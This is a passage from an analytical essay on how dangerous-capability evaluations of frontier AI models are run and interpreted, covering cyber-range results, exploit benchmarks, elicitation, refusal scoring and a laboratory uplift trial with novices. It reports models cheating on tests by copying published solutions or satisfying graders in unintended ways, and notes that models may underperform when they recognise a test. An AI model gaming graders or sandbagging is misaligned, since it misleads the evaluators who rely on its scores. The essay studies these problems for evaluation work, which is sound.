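Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a model completes all 32 steps 60 per cent of the time when nobody is watching. If a security team has an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting and stopping it at each step, the model avoids detection 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²), and the attack succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance of detection at each step, the attack succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. The model's score on the undefended range would be 6 out of 10 in both cases. But a model might work more quietly if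 it were told that alerts could end the attack, so noisy behaviour in an undefended range doesn't show that it can't work stealthily.

Other testers have added some defences. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests attacks on real web flaws and on internal networks like those of a company, AI systems completed a fair number of the tasks. Some systems altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines, and some found flaws that were not part of the benchmark.

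In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI describes its own harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers tried to build a secure network and left no deliberate way through it, unlike in The Last Ones, which has a chain of weaknesses for a model to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave it no hints.

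GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The number of attempts is less of a problem here, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed 12 times out of 12 only about 5 per cent of the time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

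The result still falls short of an attack on a defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and it had disabled the models' own safeguards. AISI had also meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the network's setup let them reach internal systems directly. They still had no login details. AISI plans to fix the mistake and to test starting points outside and inside the network.

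The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. It could be easier to attack than a real one because a small, tidy network is easier to search, or harder because it lacks the old equipment that often gives an attacker an easy way in. The NCSC noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many companies' networks. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

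### The evidence that Astra is Critical

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical three months before AISI published these results. By then it had retired its capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies instead on harder benchmarks and on tests by OpenAI's own experts and by an outside company, Irregular.

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, into working exploits. For each of 41 flaws, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It earns partial credit for progress, and full credit if any of five attempts ends with the model running code of its own choice. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

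OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with it. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 challenges, would have given no credit for this, because it requires models to use the intended flaw. Neither scoring rule is obviously better, because a real attacker would use any flaw that works, but Astra's success depended on recalling a published flaw, and the definition of Critical concerns new ones.

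OpenAI therefore built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two zero-days during the test. These two discoveries matter more for the definition of Critical than the perfect score on the original benchmark, because a benchmark made from published flaws can't directly test whether a model finds unpublished ones.

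Another internal benchmark, Sandbox Bench, does test this. It has 22 targets inspired by software in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and Sol into one. But OpenAI surrounds this software with other layers of protection, so the results aren't strong evidence about hardened systems.

The expert-led tests came closest to the definition. People who use AI to look for flaws usually guide it by suggesting where to look and stopping it when it follows a dead end. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or otherwise influence its research. Astra got an initial goal, the target's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 AI assistants under it.

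In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's built-in isolation and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra took at most 12 hours to find new flaws and build an attack that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

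Both attacks assume that the attacker has already completed a first step. The browser attack starts when the browser opens a malicious file, so the attacker must first get that file to a victim. The operating-system attack starts from an account on the machine, so the attacker must first gain access to one. Neither test measured whether Astra could complete this first step, avoid a security team afterwards, or repeat the attack across many organisations.

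Irregular tested a much wider range of targets. On its FrontierCyber benchmark, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that would let someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used database system. But it solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

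Irregular's smaller exercises also show an uneven improvement. Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85 per cent, but only 52 per cent on evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51. So the new model was better at breaking in, but not noticeably better at staying hidden. (GPT-5.2 had scored 73 per cent on evasion nine months earlier, in what OpenAI called the first version of Irregular's exercises. Irregular has probably changed the exercises since then, so this doesn't show that Astra is worse than GPT-5.2.)

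### "Many", "hardened" and "critical systems"

A model counts as Critical if it meets either of OpenAI's two conditions. The first requires it to develop zero-day exploits of every severity "without human intervention" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra clearly develops zero-day exploits, but deciding whether it met the other terms of this condition took more judgement.

OpenAI refers to "several" expert-led tests and gives the results for one browser and one operating system. If these two were a random sample of hardened products and OpenAI tried no others, a model that could break into only 22 per cent of such products would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding with both. Two successes therefore don't show that Astra could break into most hardened products, but the definition requires only "many". If there are 1,000 comparable products in the world, 22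 per cent is 220, which most people would call many. Irregular's findings in phones and databases also make it less likely that Astra is good at only a couple of targets.

The meaning of "hardened" is harder to settle. OpenAI describes the browser and the operating system as hardened, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These descriptions can both be accurate if Irregular uses a stricter standard, such as requiring every optional protection to be turned on. OpenAI's definition of High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its definition of Critical to "hardened" ones, but neither definition specifies how much protection is enough. If OpenAI had read "hardened" as "fully hardened", Irregular's results would have been evidence against the Critical rating. Testers can also easily misjudge how well protected a target is. In the browser test, Astra's first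 success was against a weaker target than the experts had realised.

It is also unclear whether a browser is a "critical system". A browser doesn't run a power station or a hospital, but hospitals and power companies use the same few browsers and operating systems as everyone else, so a single flaw could give an attacker a way into many critical organisations. A stricter reader might want new exploits for the specialised equipment that controls a power station, and neither expert-led test involved any.

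Judging whether Astra worked "without human intervention" also took some interpretation, because the experts noticed that the first browser version was too weak and told Astra to try the official release. This seems a minor intervention, since they changed the target without suggesting how to attack it. A real attacker might not have anyone who could notice the difference, but would soon find out that the attack didn't work.

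The second condition is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets. In September, the nearest published evidence was Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks. Astra solved 9 of its 10 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59 per cent. Zero Energy later provided a closer test, because the models had only a goal and had to invent techniques to reach it. Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's Critical rating. The results do support it, but the accidental head start makes it debatable whether the attacks were "end-to-end", and the targets had no security team, so they were less well defended than "hardened" might suggest.

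OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable if "hardened" means a current commercial product with its normal protections, and if "critical systems" includes the software that critical organisations depend on. Someone who reads these terms more strictly could accept all of these test results and still think that Astra falls short of the definition. More benchmark questions about V8 would not resolve the disagreement, but an agreed list of what counts as a hardened critical system might.

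### Irregular's levels and difficulty scores

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, has published a method for turning test results into capability levels. The firm supplied the 50 challenges in Google DeepMind's study and tests models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore has a commercial interest in developers adopting its methods, though this doesn't make the methods wrong.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* starts by grouping tasks by difficulty. The tester runs each task several times, calculates the success rate at each difficulty and draws a curve through the results. The curve usually starts near 100 per cent for easy tasks and falls towards zero for the hardest. The tester chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10 per cent, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to that rate.

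Suppose a model solves 100 per cent of tasks at difficulty 2, 80 per cent at difficulty 4, 30 per cent at difficulty 6 and 5 per cent at difficulty 8. If the tester joins these points with straight lines and defines the model's level as the difficulty at which its success rate falls to 10 per cent, the level is 7.6. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, it is 5.2. A low cut-off makes sense for an attacker who can try many times without being caught, and a high one for an attacker who gets a single chance. The tester therefore needs some knowledge of the attack to choose a cut-off.

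The method can also run out of difficult tasks. AISI uses a similar measure, based on the time human experts need for a task. Its suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI found that the newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a strict limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a value. If a model succeeds at every task, the curve never falls to the cut-off, and the tester learns only that the model's level is higher than the suite can measure.

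Irregular assesses risk separately from capability level, using a threat model that lists the combinations of skills that would be enough for a particular attack. An AI model poses that risk if it has all the skills in any one combination. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails does not pose the risk of attacking large company networks by itself, but one that can also exploit flaws and move between machines, even at a basic level, is much more worrying.

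The second half of Irregular's approach is scoring how difficult a task is. Its original scale, SOLVE, covered finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends it to whole operations by adding four more capabilities: gathering intelligence, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning and coordinating the operation. Scores usually run from 0 to 10. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve tasks below 4, an experienced researcher those from 4 to 6.9, and an expert those from 7 to 8.9. Tasks scored 9 or above need the very best researchers.

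Test designers divide the scenario into steps and score each step for five of the capabilities. Difficulty rises roughly exponentially with the score, so Irregular combines scores on an exponential scale instead of averaging them. For a step that uses two capabilities, with scores a and b, the combined score is ln(eᵃ + eᵇ − 1). A step that scores 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden gets ln(20.1 + 6.7 − 1), or about 3.2. The higher score largely determines the result. Irregular then combines the steps in the same way and adds one-fifth of the planning score, which applies to the whole scenario.

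Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise based on APT29, a group widely believed to work for Russian intelligence. The hardest step scores only 3.4, which is in the newcomer's range, but the whole scenario scores 5.4, which calls for an experienced researcher. Separate exercises miss the difficulty that comes from combining ten manageable steps. The total shows little about where the difficulty lies, so Irregular also publishes the score for each step.

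The formula is less objective than it looks. Irregular admits that the scale is subjective, and tries to limit this with written guidelines for each score and review by colleagues. Irregular also decides where one step ends and the next begins. If it describes a stage of the attack as two steps that each score 3.0, together they contribute 3.7, whereas a colleague who treated the stage as a single step might give it 3.0 or 3.5. The weight given to planning is only Irregular's current best estimate.

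SOLVE+ also measures how hard a task is for people, because Irregular considers human difficulty better established than difficulty for models. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A model that solves an 8-point task might therefore fail a 4-point task that the same attack requires.

Irregular suggests that the score can also indicate uplift. If a model can complete a step that normally takes an expert, a newcomer who uses the model gains expert-level ability at that step. This could help in applying a definition such as Microsoft's, which refers to attackers with low or medium skill. But the inference holds only if the newcomer can give the model the right task, recognise a failure and fit the result into the rest of the attack.

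## What a low or a high score shows

Irregular's method starts with how often a model solves each task, which depends partly on how the tester runs the test. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, or because it had too little time, poor tools or an unhelpful prompt. Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training, repeated attempts and more computing time. OpenAI describes its Astra evaluations, like those of GPT-5.2, as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

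A genuine success shows that the model can do the task in at least one set-up, but a model that fails might still succeed in a set-up the tester didn't try.

### How much elicitation changes a score

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how computing time affects results on cyber tests. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

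AISI found that models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A tight token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are usually the most similar to a real attack. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI had estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months when models could use 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens. If the 4.7-month figure holds for those models, their doubling time at the higher limit is about 2.9 months. A developer that used the slower figure to schedule its next round of tests could easily run them too late.

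A tester can check whether a larger token budget would still raise a model's score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* subtracts the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then divides the difference by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60 per cent with 25 million tokens and 63 per cent with 50 million, the gain is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 percentage points. The researchers treat a gain below one point as a sign that the score has nearly levelled off. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still gaining more than that at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are probably too low.

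More computing doesn't always help, because a model that runs out of tokens may be stuck. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 per cent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit made almost no difference.

AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. A model answering a biology question usually has no such check, so the effect may be smaller. Results from other question sets are mixed. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points. Developers should therefore measure the effect on their own biology tests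 instead of assuming it is small.

The right budget also depends on the threat model. A test with a small budget may be realistic for a novice with little money, but it is a poor way to rule out help to a well-funded group. As tokens get cheaper, novices will be able to afford more of them.

### Refusals on the tacit-knowledge test

A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, Astra scored 63.33 per cent as marked and 90.00 per cent with refusals counted as correct. The pass mark is 80 per cent. The test has 60 questions, so Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. (OpenAI includes "safe completions", partial answers that leave out hazardous details, among the refusals.)

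The result depends on what Astra would have answered to the 16 questions it refused.

| Assumption about the 16 refusals | Correct answers | Score | Compared with the 80% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would have been wrong | 38 of 60 | 63.3% | Below |
| Astra would have guessed, with a one-in-four chance | 42 of 60 | 70.0% | Below |
| Leave them out | 38 of 44 | 86.4% | Above |
| All would have been right | 54 of 60 | 90.0% | Above |

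Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach the mark, so it would have had to get at least 10 of the 16 refused questions right. That seems likely if those questions were no harder than the others, since it answered 86 per cent of the others correctly. If it mostly refused the hardest questions, it might have fallen short.

Astra passes two of OpenAI's four tests for High without the adjustment and three with it. The adjustment changes the result only on the tacit-knowledge test.

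Counting every refusal as correct overstates ability, because a model may refuse a question it couldn't have answered. A model that refused all 60 questions would score 100 per cent without knowing any biology. Better safety training can therefore raise the adjusted score even if the model has learned nothing. OpenAI found that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

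Counting refusals as correct is useful for ruling a capability out. Astra stayed below the mark on open-ended ProtocolQA even when OpenAI made this adjustment, so refusals can't explain that result. For ruling a capability in, the unadjusted score is safer because it counts only correct answers the model gave. On the tacit-knowledge test, the two scores fall on opposite sides of the mark, so the test doesn't settle whether Astra has the capability.

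SecureBio leaves refusals out of its scores, which avoids giving credit for them but can make the sample very small. When it tested an unreleased model on two of its biology tests, only Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than that model after this correction, and both had refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets 9 of the other 10 right, its corrected score is 90 per cent, although nobody knows how it would do on the 90 it refused.

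A better solution is to test a version of the model without refusal training, often called a "helpful-only" model. It answers the hazardous questions, so testers can mark its answers instead of guessing them. Testing it also better shows what someone could get from the model by defeating its safeguards. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the testers used such a version, which they call "railfree", and OpenAI switched off its separate filters for hazardous requests. AISI also has developers' cyber filters disabled to measure a model's maximum capability.

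On SHP2, one of the Critical biology tests, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40. A helpful-only model is trained somewhat differently, so its score isn't automatically an upper limit. OpenAI reports the higher of the two results, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid missing a capability.

### How a score can be too high

Test-taking skill can raise a score too. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the answer options from WMDP's biology section without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or about 32 per cent. With four options per question, random guessing would have led all three to the right answer on about 20. A model that answered those 405 correctly from the options alone and guessed the rest would score about 49 per cent, compared with 25 per cent from guessing throughout. The paper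 removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

In cyber tests, a model may find the answer or satisfy the grader in a way the tester didn't intend. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found examples in its records. On Cybench, GPT-5 and o3 sometimes found published solutions online and submitted the hidden text from them. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with data instead. The grader gave the model credit because the server was down.

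CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes attempted to cheat, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand to make sure this doesn't inflate its published results. Contamination can also inflate scores, so OpenAI built its fresh ExploitBench set.

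Even an honest attempt to improve elicitation can overstate what a user would get. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit many answers to each question on Humanity's Last Exam. When told whether each answer was right, they eventually solved about twice as many questions as on their first try. Without that feedback, they solved about 1.4 times as many, and a question still counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct. This scoring is fairly realistic for an attacker who can run an exploit and see whether it works. It is less realistic for a novice with several conflicting answers about a failed experiment, who has no answer key and may need days in the laboratory to test each one.

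A score is a lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine and the test gives the model no help that a real user would lack. A tester should mainly check whether the test drew out the model's full ability before relying on a low score, and should read the transcripts and repeat the test with new questions before relying on a high one.

### Why failing shows more than passing

If both problems are under control, a low score on an easy test is much more informative than a high one. A model that can't explain basic laboratory work despite good elicitation probably can't guide a novice through a harder project, but a model that can explain the basics may still lack many of the other skills the project needs.

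The Frontier Model Forum describes the same pattern in industry practice. Developers can treat the risk as sufficiently low if a model leaves the main bottlenecks in place. If the model removes them, developers may add precautionary safeguards or run a more realistic test. The conclusion that the risk is low depends on the premise that a model which doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies this premise in many safety cases.

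Some invented figures show why the premise needs good elicitation. Suppose a developer initially estimates a 20 per cent chance that its model could give a novice dangerous help. The table shows how that estimate changes after three different tests.

| Test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a harmless model passes | Probability of danger after a fail | Probability of danger after a pass |
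|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, good elicitation | 98% | 60% | 1% | 29% |
| Easy, poor elicitation | 70% | 45% | 12% | 28% |
| Hard and realistic, good elicitation | 60% | 3% | 9% | 83% |

If a model fails the easy test with good elicitation, the probability that it is dangerous is 0.2 × 0.02 ÷ (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 1 per cent. A pass raises the probability only from 20 to 29 per cent, because most harmless models also pass. A fail is much less reassuring with poor elicitation, because 30 per cent of dangerous models then fail.

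Passing the hard test is much better evidence that a model is dangerous than passing the easy test, but failing it is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a dangerous model could fail if some other part of the task was too difficult. This helps explain why Astra's result on open-ended ProtocolQA is not very reassuring, since a model can be useful to a novice without matching a strong expert.

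Easy tests also become less informative as models improve. If 95 per cent of harmless models pass an easy test, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20 to about 20.5 per cent. Models that recognise a test may underperform on it, which makes a low score weaker evidence that they lack the capability. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform when prompted to.

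### Righetti's argument for harder tests

In a 2024 essay for Planned Obsolescence, *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, the researcher Luca Righetti imagines the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model could teach someone with no expertise to make a biological weapon. The model does very well on general biology questions, but critics say these only test facts anyone could look up. Experts write harder questions, and the model matches PhD students who can search online. The critics then point out that knowing facts isn't the same as making a procedure work.

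If the model then passes a troubleshooting test, someone can object that a novice wouldn't know what to ask or have the practical skill to use the advice. Experts might still disagree after a laboratory study in which the model helped novices. Failure at any stage would have been reassuring, but a pass only leads people to demand a harder test.

Righetti worried that companies would run out of tests before they had convincing evidence. He thought AI might match experts on every existing test as early as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its quick biology tests no longer settled the matter either way, which was close to what he had predicted.

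He proposes starting with the evidence that would justify those measures and working backwards. His "gold standard" in Planned Obsolescence is a large randomised trial in which people with no expertise would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor, and half could use only the internet. Each person would get $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months, and success would earn a large cash prize. To make the trial safer, an expert could supervise, and a trusted team could carry out the most sensitive steps separately.

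Righetti recognises that such a trial might be impractical or unethical, and he mainly wants experts to agree in advance on tests hard enough to justify action. They would also have to agree on what counts as a worrying result, and he asks whether 5 per cent of participants succeeding would be enough or whether it should be 50. One reader asked what would follow if both groups did well. The answer in the comments was that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on AI models probably wouldn't reduce the risk much, because people could succeed without the models.

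One of Righetti's examples shows that harder tests don't remove the need for good elicitation. In it, an imaginary executive feels able to release a model because it did worse than PhD researchers on FutureHouse's protocol questions. But Righetti adds in a footnote that the researchers in that study could use tools and the models couldn't. A model with web search might have done much better, so the executive's confidence could have been a mistake.

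### False alarms and mistaken all-clears

One reply to Righetti is that a company doesn't need convincing evidence of danger before it acts, because wrongly judging a model safe could contribute to mass deaths, while a false alarm costs money and inconveniences legitimate users. AISI also warns that underestimating AI agents becomes "more consequential" as people give them more autonomy and harder tasks.

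The strength of this reply depends on how much loss the safeguards cause. If p is the probability of danger, L is the loss from a mistaken all-clear, and C is the loss from unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards are worth having when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is when p is above C ÷ (C + L). The formula assumes that the safeguards work, and it leaves out the loss they cause when the danger is real.

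If a mistaken all-clear does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should use safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above about 2 per cent. In the earlier table, only a fail on the easy test with good elicitation would bring the probability below that level, so a developer that used poor elicitation would still need safeguards after a fail.

Righetti is mainly concerned with much more burdensome measures, such as pausing development. If an unnecessary pause did as much harm as a mistaken all-clear, a pause would be justified only if the probability of danger exceeded 50 per cent, and only a pass on the hard test would raise it that high. He also quotes an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A weak test result may justify a company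 adding filters to its own model without justifying a law that stops everyone from releasing similar ones.

The two arguments are compatible because a developer can add cheaper safeguards when it can no longer rule out danger, then run a harder test to decide whether to keep them or add stronger ones. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for Astra in biology is an example of the first step.

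## Checking test scores against trials and real events

A developer that adds safeguards as a precaution still needs better evidence to decide whether they are necessary. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers. Arguments from first principles are the weakest, followed by evaluations run on a computer, then uplift trials in laboratories. Attacks or near misses that involved AI would be the strongest.

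Stronger evidence is harder to get. An argument is easy to make, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that a model's programming skill carries over to biology. An attack would persuade far more people, but only after it had done its damage, and investigators might still struggle to show that the AI made the difference. SecureBio guesses that the first offenders will be people who needed only a little help from AI to succeed, and it notes that the investigation of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years.

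A lack of attacks is also weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1 to 2 per cent. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from 90 to 82 per cent, so a decade without one would do little to show whether the risk had doubled.

SecureBio argues that evaluations are worth having because testers can afford to repeat them. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a trial with enough participants costs millions. Testers can run a finished benchmark on every new model, but researchers might manage a proper trial only once a year.

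The difference in cost between trials and benchmarks may be smaller than it appears. METR says the trial by Hong and colleagues, which one of its researchers helped run, cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Models beat experts on most benchmarks within months, so a developer that uses benchmarks to rule out danger has to keep paying for harder ones. METR thinks the main shortage is people who can run trials, since this one took four people more than a year.

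Trials also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. A reader of SecureBio's essay replied that this matters less when a trial finds that a model helps novices, because a more capable successor presumably does too. A trial that finds no benefit is much less informative about the next model.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All of them had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

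The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the "core sequence", and completing all three was the main outcome. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

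| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

Only the difference among regular attenders was statistically significant. It calls for some caution, because people who kept coming with AI may have differed from those who kept coming without it. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of those steps than of the group without AI.

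Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 28 per cent would succeed with AI, with a range of 15 to 52 per cent. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

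People drew different lessons from the trial. Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, describes a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* METR reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded and one fewer in the other group, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. The 95 per cent range for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

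Hong and colleagues calculated how likely they were to detect a real effect, given how few people succeeded without AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Even if it had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73 per cent.

The trial does rule out a gain from AI as large as forecasters expected. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. That would have been about 21 people in the AI group, but only 4 finished. The forecast gain was 15 percentage points, while a rough 95 per cent range for the difference between the groups runs from 10 points in favour of the internet to 7 in favour of AI.

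But the forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), and the trial doesn't exclude that. Both the success rate and the multiplier can matter for a capability level. The 5.2 per cent success rate may somewhat reassure an evaluator who wants to know whether a typical novice could succeed with AI. However, if the evaluator is estimating expected harm, as Google DeepMind's definition requires, a doubling even from a low rate would be a concern, because it would double the expected number of successes.

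Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified the DNA assembly, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Other features made success harder. Participants worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks and couldn't study the subject at home. Ho and Berg note that real attackers may have more time and determination. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

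Laboratory uplift also doesn't directly measure the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial found that AI increased success fivefold. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, but it shows that they expected other obstacles to remain.

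### Why high scores didn't help novices more

Hong and colleagues chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. One was o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists tested against it. Another, Claude Opus 4, had matched or beaten people on three of the four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic used. The models' knowledge did not fully carry over to the participants' experiments.

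Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied novices solving problems at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. So AI can help novices a great deal with tasks that involve no laboratory work.

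Even on tasks done at a computer, the models alone often did better than novices using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the figures for the Virology Capabilities Test: 22 per cent for experts, 28 per cent for novices with AI, and 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models alone. Those models are probably newer than the ones the novices used, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, Zhang's study suggests that users fail to draw on some of a model's ability even before they begin lab work.

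Some researchers thought the laboratory result confirmed that novices mainly lack tacit knowledge, while others thought the models weren't good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to look for the cause. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection before doing any laboratory work.

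In the AI group, 60 people requested materials and 12 assembled the DNA correctly. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and another 4 had used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded even with perfect technique, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 ÷ 29). The original count had made laboratory skills look like the main problem because it recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials, including many who had requested several pieces, only some of which were right.

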